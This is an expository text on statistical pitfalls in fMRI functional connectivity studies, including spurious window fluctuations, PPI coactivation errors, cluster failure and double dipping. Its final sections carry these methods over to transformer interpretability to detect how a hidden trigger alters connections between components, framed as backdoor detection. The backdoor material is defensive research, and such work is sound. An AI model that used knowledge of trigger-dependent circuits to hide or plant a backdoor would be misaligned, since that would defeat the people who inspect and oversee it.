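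### Slow signals in short windows

A sliding-window correlation can fluctuate even when the signals have no noise and their relationship is fixed. Leonardi and Van De Ville (2014) showed this with two sine waves in *On spurious and real fluctuations of dynamic functional connectivity during rest*. Suppose that both waves repeat every 40 seconds and one runs five seconds behind the other. Over a long recording, their correlation is 0.71. But a 20-second window covers only half a cycle, so the estimate swings between 0.05 and 0.94 depending on which half it covers. A 40-second window covers a full cycle and gives 0.71 at every position.

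They therefore recommend that the window be at least as long as the slowest wave in the data:

$$w \ge \frac{1}{f_{min}}$$

Here *w* is the window length in seconds and $f_{min}$ is the lowest frequency present. A researcher who wants a shorter window should first filter out frequencies below 1/*w*. Torabi and colleagues used 44-second windows but removed only frequencies below 0.01 Hz (periods longer than 100 seconds). Waves with periods between 44 and 100 seconds remained, and by this rule they could produce false fluctuations.

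With a 20-second window, filtering would have to remove everything below 0.05 Hz, which is much of the resting-state signal that researchers want to study. At one measurement every two seconds, the window would contain only ten measurements, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to differ significantly from zero. A longer window reduces both problems but smooths away real changes much shorter than the window.

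### Surrogate data

Windowed correlations fluctuate even when connectivity is constant, so researchers need to know how much fluctuation to expect in that case. They usually cannot calculate this for real signals, so they generate artificial recordings, called surrogate data, that resemble the real recording but have constant connectivity. They then compute the same statistic on the real recording and on each surrogate. If the real value exceeds 95% of the surrogate values, they reject the null hypothesis, which is the assumption used to generate the surrogates.

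Phase randomisation starts with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each region's signal as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a size and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. The researcher shifts the phase of every wave by a random amount, using the same shift for both regions at each frequency, and adds the waves back together. The resulting surrogate keeps each region's mix of slow and fast waves and the overall correlation between the regions, but any event that happened at a particular moment is now spread across the recording.

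Autoregressive simulation gets there by fitting an equation that predicts each measurement from earlier ones:

$$X_t = A_1 X_{t-1} + \dots + A_m X_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t$$

$X_t$ contains the activity of all regions at time *t*, the matrices *A* are fixed, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the prediction error. The researcher then runs the equation forward with randomly drawn errors to simulate new recordings.

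| Surrogate method | What it preserves | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Phase randomisation, different shifts for each region | Each region's frequencies | The signals are stationary, linear, Gaussian and unrelated to each other |
| Phase randomisation, same shifts for both regions | Each region's frequencies and the correlation between them | The signals are stationary, linear and Gaussian |
| Autoregressive simulation | Whatever the fitted equation captures | The signals are stationary, linear and Gaussian |

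"Stationary" means the probabilities governing the signals do not change over time. "Linear" means the signals follow a rule like the equation above, and "Gaussian" means their values follow a bell curve.

Hindriks and colleagues found that earlier studies had mistakenly used different shifts for each region, which tests whether the correlation is constant *and zero*. Estimates of a strong correlation vary less than estimates of a weak one. With 30 independent measurements, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 0.07 if the true correlation is 0.8, but 0.19 if it is zero. If two regions are strongly correlated, estimates from surrogates with zero correlation would therefore vary too much and could hide a real change in the regions' correlation.

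Liégeois, Laumann and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Temporal Fluctuations in Resting-State Functional Connectivity MRI* that, even with the correct surrogates, rejecting the null hypothesis may mean only that the signals are nonlinear or non-Gaussian, not that connectivity is changing. They also found that fitting the autoregressive equation to two regions at a time, a common shortcut, produces more false positives than fitting all regions together.

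The test can also reject stationarity because the noise changed partway through the scan, which alters the correlation even if the coupling stays the same, as in the beta-series example. The rejection is correct, because the data are not stationary, but it is not evidence that the coupling changed.

### How much data the test needs

Hindriks and colleagues first measured the power of the standard test in simulations, where they could set how much the true correlation varied. In the simplest case, with separate windows of *K* measurements and a true correlation that is constant within each one, the variance of the windowed correlations is about

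$$\frac{1}{K} + \eta^2$$

where *η* is the standard deviation of the true correlation over time. If *K* is 30 and *η* is 0.2, sampling error contributes 0.033 and the real changes contribute 0.040.

In a ten-minute scan, the test detected large, slow changes (*η* = 0.5, with a typical cycle of two minutes) 69% of the time. It detected small changes (*η* = 0.1) less than 10% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate of 5%. At *η* = 0.2, it detected changes about 15% of the time in a five-minute scan and only about 50% of the time in a 50-minute one. Changes with a cycle shorter than 30 seconds were undetectable at any strength. The paper's summary calls detection in a typical ten-minute session "almost impossible", which fits the weaker changes better than the strongest ones.

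The real data came from three anaesthetised macaques, each scanned 25 times, and 24 people, each scanned twice. The researchers used two-minute windows and phase-randomised surrogates that preserved the correlations. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 94,830 pairs of regions in the macaques or the 2,145 pairs in the humans showed a significant change in any single session. Averaging the statistic across sessions did not produce a significant pair either.

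Hindriks and colleagues obtained significant results only when they also averaged over each region's connections to all other regions. In one macaque, 213 of 436 regions were then significant, and the other two macaques gave similar results. In the human data, all 66 regions were significant, but only about 30% were with an alternative statistic based on how far and how long the correlation strayed from its median. They conclude that most functional connections are dynamic, which seems too strong because they did not identify any specific pair of regions whose connection changed. Their result supports the weaker claim that the signals are not stationary somewhere among a region's many connections.

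Averaging the standard deviation across sessions helps because it rises whether a correlation increases or decreases, so the changes need not happen at the same moment in every session. But the changes do have to be common, because averaging would dilute a change that occurred in only one session in 25. Rare triggers in unlabelled text cause the same problem.

### What the null models leave open

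Liégeois and colleagues applied the tests to scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, and could not reject the null hypothesis for most participants. Laumann and others had reported something similar in 2017, after simulating data with a fixed correlation structure and sorting the windows into states. The resulting clusters were almost indistinguishable from those in real scans.

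Miller, Abrol and colleagues (2018) replied in *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* that such simulations are poor null models. They argued that "stationary" describes the process that generates recordings, rather than any one recording. For example, a process could take a signal with three clearly different stretches, start it at a random point each time, and wrap the end round to the beginning. Every recording would contain the three stretches, but the process would be stationary because no moment differs from any other across many recordings. They also showed that random noise, filtered to a narrow band of frequencies, can contain distinct stretches of strong and weak activity. If the surrogates contain the pattern the researcher is looking for, a real recording may not stand out from them even though its connectivity did vary.

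Miller and colleagues go further and call it misguided to test whether brain dynamics exist, since a living brain is always changing. They are right that failing to detect changes does not establish constant connectivity, and the low power that Hindriks and colleagues measured is another reason not to conclude that. But the test checks whether windowed correlations reveal the changes. If a fixed rule plus random noise produces equally large fluctuations, a researcher can't infer from the fluctuations alone that a particular connection changed.

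Liégeois and colleagues take a middle position, that connectivity can have a structure in time without the brain switching between states. They used an autoregressive model, which has fixed coefficients but describes how activity in one region leads to activity in another a moment later. A single correlation leaves this out. In their data, the autoregressive model explained the fluctuations better than a model with constant correlations or a popular model with discrete states.

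The dispute has since moved from the statistics to their interpretation. *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity* (Lurie, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) brought together researchers with differing views, who agreed on definitions but left open whether connectivity at rest truly varies over time. *Interpreting null models of resting-state functional MRI dynamics* (Liégeois, Yeo and Van De Ville) argues that passing a null-model test should not be mandatory. *Dynamic functional connectivity to tile the spatiotemporal mosaic of brain states* (Van De Ville and Liégeois, 2024) accepts that a strong enough null model can reproduce many of the features researchers extract from resting scans, but maintains that these features can still reflect neuronal activity.

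Laumann and colleagues accept that connectivity changes over minutes, with tasks and with alertness, but they expect the spontaneous changes to be small. In one data set they discuss, nine people performed five tasks on each of ten days. Stable differences between people explained at least half of the variance in connectivity, while task effects shared across people explained about 5%. They doubt that changes in thought during rest would have larger effects than the tasks did. Sleepiness could also explain changes seen during rest, since about a third of supposedly awake people enter light sleep within three minutes of the start of a scan with their eyes closed. Only 8% of the studies in their survey monitored alertness.

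Both camps want more information about what the person was doing. Van De Ville and Liégeois recommend naturalistic experiments, which lie between rest and a conventional task. Laumann and colleagues recommend monitoring alertness and scanning the same person repeatedly, for example in different moods. Each would provide some of the labels that a resting scan lacks.

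## How often do brain studies report connectivity changes that are not real?

The share of false reports depends on the experiment, the regression and the corrections that researchers choose, so no single figure covers all connectivity studies. Cole, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates*, analysed the same simulated brain scans in several ways. They used a threshold at which a valid test would wrongly report a change for 1% of pairs of regions with no connection between them. The actual rate ranged from 0.94% to 42.58%, depending on the correction.

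These errors occur even though the researcher knows exactly when the task was on. They are separate from the window artefacts that affect resting scans.

### Coactivation

The PPI regression has a term for the task, which should remove any rise in activity that two regions merely share. In fMRI, this works only if the researcher assumes the right shape for the blood response, which differs between people and between regions. If the assumed shape is wrong, part of the shared rise stays in both signals at the same moments, so the signals correlate.

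Cole and colleagues first illustrated the problem using two random signals with a correlation of −0.10. When they raised both signals by the same amount during two task blocks, the correlation over the whole recording rose to 0.79. Within the blocks it was still −0.07, so leaving out the rest periods would have removed the inflation. They then spread the signals out over time to imitate a blood response, and the correlation over the whole recording was 0.95. Leaving out the rest periods no longer removed the inflation, because both signals now climbed slowly together at the start of each block. Subtracting each signal's average response to a block brought the correlation down to −0.04.

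Their larger simulation had 300 regions in three groups of 100. The third group had no connections to the other two, so any reported change in connectivity between it and the other two was false. In each of 24 simulated people, the researchers stimulated 25 regions in the first group and 25 in the third at the same time, then compared the correlations between regions during stimulation with those at rest. The false-positive rate was 1.99% in the simulated neural activity and 42.58% in the simulated blood signals.

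The usual correction fits a standard blood response curve to the timing of the task and removes it. This left a false-positive rate of 20.34%, only slightly better than the 25.43% left by a deliberately wrong version with the curve flipped.

A finite impulse response (FIR) model does not assume a curve. Apart from a constant, it is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} h_k\, o_{t-k} + r_t$$

where *y* is a region's signal, *o* is 1 when a block begins and 0 otherwise, and $h_k$ is the region's average response *k* measurements after the beginning of a block. The researcher estimates every $h_k$ separately and then computes connectivity from the remainder, $r_t$. The response can have any shape, as long as it is the same in every block. A basis set is a compromise that builds each region's response from a few standard curves, five in this simulation.

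Cole and colleagues also applied the corrections to real scans of 75 people doing seven tasks, covering 64,620 pairs of brain regions. One comparison was between two versions of a memory task. In the 2-back version, people judge whether a picture matches the one shown two pictures earlier, and in the easier 0-back version they compare it with a fixed target.

| Correction | False positives in the simulation | Real scans: connections stronger than at rest | Real scans: connections that differed between 2-back and 0-back |
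|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58% | 7.22% | 28.14% |
| Standard response | 20.34% | 4.90% | 24.97% |
| Basis set | 1.05% | 3.01% | 12.92% |
| FIR | 0.94% | 2.49% | 2.89% |

In the simulation, the flexible corrections also missed slightly fewer real changes. The share missed was 14.48% without correction, 13.67% with FIR and 12.82% with the basis set.

If FIR removed every false positive from the real scans and nothing else, then 65.5% of the increases reported without correction were false, as were 49.2% of those reported after the standard correction. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 42.58%, because they are shares of the reported changes, while the 42.58% is a share of the pairs that had no connection. They also depend on that assumption about FIR, which nobody can check in real scans. The last column gives some reason to doubt it, because FIR and the basis set performed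 almost equally well in the simulation, but the basis set yielded more than four times as many changes on the memory task. Cole and colleagues trust the FIR figure more because FIR can fit any response, though they concede that it may also remove some real covariation. We can't use the simulation to decide between the two methods, because all its blood responses came from one family of curves, which a basis set is well suited to fit.

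Coactivation can also make a connection look weaker. During the memory task, activity rose in visual regions and fell in the default mode network, which is usually less active during demanding tasks. Without correction, the estimated connectivity between the visual regions and this network was too low. Real changes in connectivity also do not simply follow activation. *Toward task connectomics* (2019) reports that connectivity sometimes decreased between regions that a task had activated together.

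Some researchers now avoid PPI for this reason. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior*, for example, removed task responses with FIR and then correlated what was left. But FIR requires a record of events, and it can remove only the responses to events that the researcher has listed. Participants' mistakes can cause large responses in many regions at once, and few analyses include these mistakes as events.

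A newer remedy may need less of this information. Partial correlation measures how two regions relate after removing what the other regions can explain, and a regularised version also sets weak links to zero. *Unveiling the cognitive relevance of functional connectivity through deconfounding* (Cole, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regularised version removed 99.8% of the confounding from task stimuli and worked better than the best methods for regressing out task timing.

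### Two methods with the same name

Masharipov, Knyazeva and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of whole-brain task-modulated functional connectivity methods for fMRI task connectomics*, simulated 100 brain regions in four groups. In one test, the task activated some regions together but changed no connections. Standard PPI still produced significant connectivity differences between all regions, even after correction for the number of tests. Generalised PPI, which has separate terms for each condition, produced none. Running FIR first also eliminated the false differences from standard PPI.

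Generalised PPI's protection against coactivation depends on deconvolution, the step that estimates neural activity from the blood signal. Masharipov and colleagues also ran the method without this step and found no such protection. Common software packages such as FSL and CONN use the version without deconvolution. A paper that reports only "generalised PPI" therefore omits a detail that readers need to judge whether its findings are real.

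Another variant, correlational PPI, fails for a reason that is easy to see in the algebra. It multiplies each region's signal by the task variable *p* and correlates the two products. Suppose *p* is 1 in condition A and −1 in condition B. Multiplying the products for regions *i* and *j* gives

$$(s_i\,p)(s_j\,p) = s_i s_j\,p^2 = s_i s_j$$

The sign that distinguished the conditions has disappeared. In the simulation, the map that should have shown the difference between A and B correlated at 0.96 with a map of their sum.

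### A badly built interaction term

Subtracting the mean from the task variable, or mean-centring it, makes no difference to the interaction estimate in ordinary PPI, as explained earlier. With deconvolution it does matter. If *s* is the seed's blood signal, *p* the centred task variable and *c* the constant that centring would have removed, the uncentred interaction term is

$$H\!\left(H^{-1}(s)\,(p+c)\right) = H\!\left(H^{-1}(s)\,p\right) + c\,\hat{s}, \qquad \hat{s} = H\!\left(H^{-1}(s)\right)$$

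As before, $H^{-1}$ is deconvolution and *H* is its reverse. If deconvolution were perfect, $\hat{s}$ would equal *s*, and the regression's separate term for *s* would absorb the extra piece. But deconvolution suppresses fast fluctuations, so $\hat{s}$ is a smoother copy of *s*. A region that always correlates with the seed can match this copy better than the original, and some of that constant correlation is then included in the interaction estimate.

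*Common pitfalls during model specification in psychophysiological interaction analysis* (He, Tahayori and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers scanned 201 people, 94 of whom had seizure disorders, while the participants judged whether made-up words rhymed or whether patterns of slashes matched. The seed was in the left fusiform gyrus, a visual region that is active during reading. Without centring, the seed appeared more strongly connected to regions all over the brain during rhyming. With centring, it appeared more strongly connected only to language regions. Nobody knows the true connections in these people, but the mathematics gives a good reason to distrust the uncentred map.

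Whether failing to centre *p* produces false positives depends on the design of the experiment. If *p* is 1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and both take up equal time, its mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing. Masharipov and colleagues simulated a task with 96 trials on which people had to respond and 32 on which they had to stop. Standard PPI without centring showed changes within modules whose connections had stayed the same. Either centring *p* or using generalised PPI removed these false positives.

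He and colleagues found a second problem, in how the widely used program SPM prepares the seed signal. SPM prewhitens the data, multiplying it by a matrix *W* that removes autocorrelation, both when it extracts the seed signal and when it fits the regression. The seed term therefore becomes *WWs*, while the target signal is *Wy*. The first *W* also distorts the signal before deconvolution. Multiplying the extracted signal by $W^{-1}$ corrects the problem.

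### Checking the seed itself

Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by using the seed region as its own target. Then *y* equals *s*, so the coefficient for the seed should be 1 and the coefficient for the interaction should be zero. A significant interaction means that something is wrong with the model.

In He and colleagues' data, a popular PPI toolbox produced this false interaction under its default settings, which neither centre the task variable nor include the prewhitening fix. When they fixed the prewhitening without centring the task variable, the interaction disappeared but implausible effects remained across the brain, so a model can pass the check and still be badly wrong.

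Comparing groups makes the errors harder to notice. The patients and the healthy participants had similar false effects, which largely cancelled when the researchers subtracted one group's map from the other's. The uncentred analysis still showed some group differences, while the centred one showed none. The errors were also hard to notice when the researchers related connectivity to reading scores. Depending on the settings, the uncentred analyses missed or weakened relationships that appeared with the full correction, or added others.

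He and colleagues surveyed 164 PPI papers published from 2018 to 2022 to see how common the centring error is. They judged 16 likely to be affected and 82 unlikely to be, and the other 66 did not contain enough information to tell. About 10% of the papers would be affected if none of those 66 had the error, and 50% if all of them did. Some of the 82 might be affected too, because the researchers cleared papers with unclear methods if those papers showed no interaction at the seed. These percentages are shares of papers with a probable modelling error, which may still contain some correct findings.

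### False signs of direction

A regression slope equals the covariance of the two signals divided by the variance of the seed. Suppose the covariance is 0.5 and both regions have a variance of 1, so the slope is 0.5 in either direction. If unrelated activity during the task doubles the first region's variance, the slope falls to 0.25 with that region as the seed but stays at 0.5 with it as the target. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for a weakening of the first region's influence on the second. Masharipov and colleagues produced this asymmetry by adding unrelated signals to one module. In their brain simulation, coactivation also caused the asymmetry, and FIR or generalised PPI removed it.

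They then tested whether generalised PPI with deconvolution could recover real differences in direction. With twice the usual number of task blocks, little measurement noise and identical blood responses everywhere, it got the sign of every altered connection right, but none of the connections was statistically significant at their threshold. With shorter scans, more noise and, above all, varying blood responses, the method could hardly identify direction.

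### Small samples

The most common sample size in the papers that He and colleagues surveyed was 23 people. In their own data, the average interaction effect was about 0.4 times its standard deviation across people. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time takes at least 52 people, which agrees with the simulations by Masharipov and colleagues.

With 23 people, the power is about 45% for a single test at the 5% level. At a threshold of 0.001, which is common in whole-brain searches, the power falls to about 6% with 23 people and is only about 29% with 52.

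Low power raises the share of reported changes that are false, even though it does not raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a task alters 100 of 1,000 connections, and a researcher tests them all at the 5% level. About 45 of the 900 unchanged connections will appear to have changed. With 80% power, the researcher also finds 80 real changes, so 36% of the reported changes are false. With 45% power, the researcher finds only 45 real changes, so half of the reported changes are false.

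The changes that a small study detects will also look too large. With 23 people, an observed effect size has to exceed 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, so if the true effect size is 0.4, every significant result overestimates it.

Many small studies found significant interactions, which may seem odd given their size. He and colleagues suggest that, without centring, these interactions may have come partly from the seed's constant correlation with other regions, which is much easier to detect.

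### Cluster thresholds

A PPI map contains a test for every voxel, so some voxels will pass almost any threshold by chance. To deal with this, researchers often first keep the voxels that pass a lenient threshold, such as p < 0.01, and then look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that are larger than noise alone would usually produce. The second step requires an assumption about how strongly noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels.

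Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested that assumption in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and ran about three million group analyses as if the people had been doing various tasks. Since there had been no task, every significant cluster was false. At most 5% of the analyses should have contained a false cluster, but up to 70% did with some settings of the standard software. Noise in real scans is correlated over longer distances than in the software's statistical model, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the model predicts. The rates were much closer to 5% when the first threshold was 0.001, which He and colleagues used. Permutation tests, which estimate the size of chance clusters by repeatedly shuffling the data, mostly gave the right rate.

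The 70% is a family-wise rate, the share of analyses with at least one false cluster. It does not mean that 70% of published clusters are false, since an analysis with one false cluster may also have found several real ones.

Eklund and colleagues at first suggested that their results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, close to the entire literature. They later corrected this, and the revised text refers only to "a number of" studies. In a 2019 follow-up, they estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic method. Robert Cox and other developers of AFNI, one of the packages tested, objected that the 70% was an extreme case and that most of the rates were far lower. Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, argued that the results supported the standard method as long as researchers used the stricter first threshold. The critics are right that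 the 70% figure was not typical, but the lenient threshold was in common use, and test settings that gave valid results in one design could fail in another.

### Circular analysis

Even a valid test gives wrong answers if researchers choose what to test using the same data they test it on. Suppose that none of 1,000 connections changes during a task. A researcher estimates the change in each, picks the ten largest increases, and tests them on the same data. They will average about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which looks highly significant. In new scans of the same people, they will average about zero.

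Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues named this circular analysis, or double dipping, in 2009. They examined 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found that 42% contained at least one such analysis. The share of papers with false conclusions may be lower, because a real effect will survive a proper test, usually at a smaller size.

The remedy is to make the choice with separate data. Cole and colleagues, for instance, used brain regions that other researchers had already mapped. The effect size of 0.4 from He and colleagues, however, comes from clusters that had already proved significant in the same scans, so it is probably somewhat too high, and 52 people may be too few.

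Choosing a region by one measure and testing it on another is safe only if errors in the first measure do not carry over to the second. Researchers often place the seed where the task caused the most activity, as He and colleagues did, and then test for changes in connectivity. This is reasonable if the model is correct, because activation and connectivity are separate effects. But in all seven tasks that Cole and colleagues analysed, regions with stronger activation tended to have more distorted connectivity estimates. So if the correction for coactivation is poor, a seed placed in the most active region is especially likely to show false changes in connectivity.

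## What in a transformer corresponds to a connection that changes with context?

A researcher can adapt PPI and DCM to a language model by replacing time points with prompts and the task with the trigger. In a transformer, the researcher can also change the seed's output and compute the effect on the target. This measures connection strength better than a regression slope does, because slopes come from passive recordings, which mislead brain researchers in the ways just described.

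### A connection as a derivative

Let *s* be the output of a seed component, such as an attention head in layer 5, and *y* the output of a target in a later layer. The strength of the connection on a prompt *x* is the derivative

$$J(x) = \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial s}\right|_{x}$$

This is the change in *y* per unit change in *s*, for a very small push to *s* with the text held fixed. Both outputs are vectors, so *J* is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. A researcher can reduce it to one number by pushing *s* along one direction and measuring the change in *y* along another. The examples below treat *s* and *y* as single numbers.

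This definition fits how some neuroscientists use the term "effective connectivity". *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the Jacobian as the quantity that perturbation experiments measure and effective-connectivity models estimate. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which uses a simulated zebrafish, defines effective connectivity as the derivative of each neuron's next state with respect to every neuron's current state.

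The effect of the trigger on the connection is then

$$\Delta J = J(x_{\text{trigger}}) - J(x_{\text{sham}})$$

where the two prompts are the same text with the real trigger and with a sham trigger. DCM's matrix *B* has the same form. In DCM's equation, the derivative of the rate of change with respect to activity is *A* without the task and *A* + *B* with it, so the difference between them is *B*.

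| Brain study | Language model |
|---|---|
| Time point in a scan | Prompt |
| Task on or off | Trigger or sham trigger |
| Seed and target regions | Two components, with the seed in an earlier layer |
| *A*, the baseline connections | *J* without the trigger |
| *B*, the task's effect on connections | Δ*J* |
| *C*, the inputs' direct effect on regions | The trigger's effect on how active a component is |

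Unlike *A*, which is constant throughout an experiment, *J* varies from one prompt to the next even when none contains the trigger. A single Δ*J* therefore means little, and the researcher has to check whether Δ*J* differs from zero consistently over many pairs of prompts.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a tool that averages the derivative between two layers over a large body of text. This helps identify what a layer usually contributes, but it would dilute the effect of a rare trigger, just as averaging over scanning sessions dilutes a rare change.

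### Three ways a trigger can change a connection

The weights are fixed, so the derivative can change only through the numbers in its formula that the model computes from the text. These are the attention weights, the slopes or gates in the MLP layers, and the normalisation factors. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that freezing all three for a given input makes the whole calculation from input to output almost exactly linear. A trigger could therefore act through little else in the models it covers.

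**Attention.** *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the connection that an attention head makes between two features as a fixed weight multiplied by the attention between their positions. In the earlier example, a trigger raised the attention from 0.02 to 0.98. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the connection would rise from 0.01 to 0.49.

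That product leaves something out, because the seed can also affect where the head attends. Let $v_k$ be what the head would copy from position *k*, and $a_k$ its attention to that position. The full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s} = \sum_k a_k \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial s} + \sum_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s}\, v_k$$

When a head attends over two positions, the attention weight $a$ on one of them changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$ with respect to that position's score. This rate is 0.25 when the head splits its attention evenly and about 0.02 when $a$ is 0.98. So when a trigger fixes a head's attention on one position, the content there has more influence on the head's output, and small changes in the scores have less effect on where the head attends.

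Researchers often freeze the attention weights and keep only the left-hand sum. Kamath and colleagues developed their method because this omits why a head attended where it did, which is central to the computation on many prompts. If a trigger works by redirecting head Q towards the output of head P, the frozen derivative correctly shows a stronger connection from P to Q, but it omits the connection from the trigger to Q's attention that caused the change. To find such connections, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) isolates the signals in the residual stream that determine where heads attend.

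**MLP gates.** In an MLP layer, the strength of a connection through a neuron depends on the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. Many recent models also multiply each neuron's signal by a gate computed from the same residual stream. If a trigger raises the gate from 0.1 to 2, the same change in the signal has 20 times as much effect. *Simultaneously Determining Regional Heterogeneity and Connection Directionality from Neural Activity* (2025) models the effective connection between two brain regions similarly, as a fixed coupling multiplied by several factors that depend on activity, including the slope of a region's response curve.

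**Normalisation.** The model rescales the residual stream before each head or MLP layer uses it. RMSNorm, the common version, divides the vector by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average of its squared entries. Suppose the root mean square is 1 on ordinary text, and the trigger adds an unrelated vector whose root mean square is 1.73. The root mean square of the sum is then 2, because the squares add up to 1 + 3 = 4. This halves the strength of almost every connection that passes through this position into the next component. Someone who tests the connections one at a time might report hundreds of changes that all have this one cause.

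It is easy to confuse a stronger connection with a more active source. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw graphs of how a model reached a particular output. The value on each edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is a derivative that leaves out changes in attention and normalisation. If a trigger raises $a_s$ from 0.5 to 3 while $w_{s \to t}$ stays at 0.4, the edge grows from 0.2 to 1.2. This is the right number for explaining the output, but the connection has not changed. In DCM's terms, the trigger has acted through *C* and left *B* at zero. A researcher looking for altered connections should compare $w_{s \to t}$ between contexts instead.

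### Direct and total influence

Head P in layer 5 can influence head Q in layer 12 directly, through the residual stream alone, or indirectly, through components in between. If each of the six layers between them has 32 heads and an MLP, about 165 billion possible routes connect the two heads, even at a single token position.

The total influence of one head on another is the sum of the effects along all routes between them. Suppose the direct connection from P to Q has a strength of 0.3, and P also influences an intermediate head R with a strength of 0.8. If a trigger raises the strength of the connection from R to Q from 0 to 0.5, the total influence of P on Q rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, although neither of P's direct connections has changed. Mohapatra and Bassett measure total influence, because they perturb a head and let everything after it respond.

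Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a method called path patching to isolate the direct part. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give P its output from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its output from the original.
3. Record the input that Q would receive in this run.
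4. Run the original prompt a last time, give Q the recorded input, let everything after Q respond, and measure the change in the logits.

Ordinary activation patching would let R respond to the change in P. Here R stays frozen in step 2, so the route through R contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond, so their "direct" effects include routes through MLPs. Measuring only the effect that travels straight through the residual stream would also require freezing the MLPs.

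"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads in late layers copy "Mary" to the output, and four earlier heads directly affect where these copying heads attend. Patching the connections from all four earlier heads at once made the copying heads attend more to "John".

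To test a trigger, one can stop after step 3 and compare how Q responds with the trigger and with the sham. The push to P should be the same size in both contexts. If the altered prompt shifted P's output by 2 with the trigger and by 0.5 with the sham, a constant connection of 0.4 would produce responses of 0.8 and 0.2, which could be mistaken for a change in the connection.

A direct connection from P to Q can change only at Q, the receiving end. The residual stream passes P's output along by addition, so any change must come from Q's normalisation or attention, or from its gates if Q is an MLP layer.

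Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

where all four *x*'s are normally the same input. By treating them as separate copies, a researcher can put different text into $x_3$ alone and so test only the path that runs through both layers.

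Even simple behaviours can spread over many paths. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small transformer continues repeated text, the paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6%. The right components also seem much easier to find than the connections between them. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), which searches for complete paths from input to output, recovered 97.5% of the components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but only 47.6% of the connections.

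### Two heads that respond to the same signal

A regression can report a changed connection between two heads that do not affect each other at all. Let *z* be a signal that varies from one triggered prompt to another, for instance because the trigger is a situation that some prompts describe more clearly than others. Both heads respond to it:

$$s = z + e_1, \qquad y = z + e_2$$

The terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are each head's response to the rest of the text. They are independent, and each has variance 1. On clean prompts *z* is always zero, so *s* and *y* are unrelated and the slope is 0. On triggered prompts *z* also has variance 1. The covariance of *s* and *y* is then 1 and the variance of *s* is 2, so the slope is 0.5.

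PPI would give an interaction of 0.5. Its separate term for the trigger does not remove fluctuations within a condition, and neither does subtracting the average response, as FIR does in brain studies. Collecting more data makes the false interaction more statistically significant. With 200 prompts of each kind, it is already about five standard errors from zero.

An intervention exposes the error. Adding 1 to *s* on a triggered prompt leaves *y* unchanged, because *y* depends on *z* and not on *s*. The derivative is 0 with and without the trigger, so Δ*J* is also 0.

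The architecture alone can sometimes rule out a connection. Heads in the same layer all read from the same residual stream, so they cannot influence each other within one run of the model. If a regression shows a changed connection between two such heads, the result must come from coactivation or chance.

### A slope that changes without a gate

Now suppose that the seed does influence the target, through the simplest nonlinear function:

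$$y = \max(0, s)$$

The value of *s* stays near −2 on clean prompts and near +2 on triggered prompts. The slope is 0 on clean prompts, where *y* is always zero, and 1 on triggered prompts, where *y* equals *s*. This time, intervening on *s* gives the same result as the regression. A small change to *s* has no effect on *y* on a clean prompt and changes *y* by the same amount on a triggered one.

But the trigger has only raised *s*. The same rule relates *s* to *y* on every prompt, so the trigger has not opened a gate between them. With a gate, the rule would be *y* = *gs*, and the trigger would raise *g* from 0 to 1 through a path other than *s*.

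Whether the slope's increase counts as a changed connection depends on what one holds constant. If a connection changed only when its rule changed, no connection in a language model would ever change, because *y* = *gs* is a fixed rule with two inputs and the whole transformer is a fixed function of its input text. It seems more useful to count both the slope's increase and a change in *g* as changes in local connection strength, and then to ask whether the seed's own level explains the change.

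The researcher can answer that question with one further intervention, raising *s* from −2 to +2 on a clean prompt and measuring the slope at +2. If *y* = max(0, *s*), the slope is now 1, just as on a triggered prompt. If the trigger acts through a gate, the slope is still 0 because nothing has opened the gate.

Either kind of change would be a useful clue for detecting a backdoor. The difference between them matters more for explaining or removing it. If there is a gate, one has to find what controls it, and if there isn't, one has to look upstream of *s* for what raised it.

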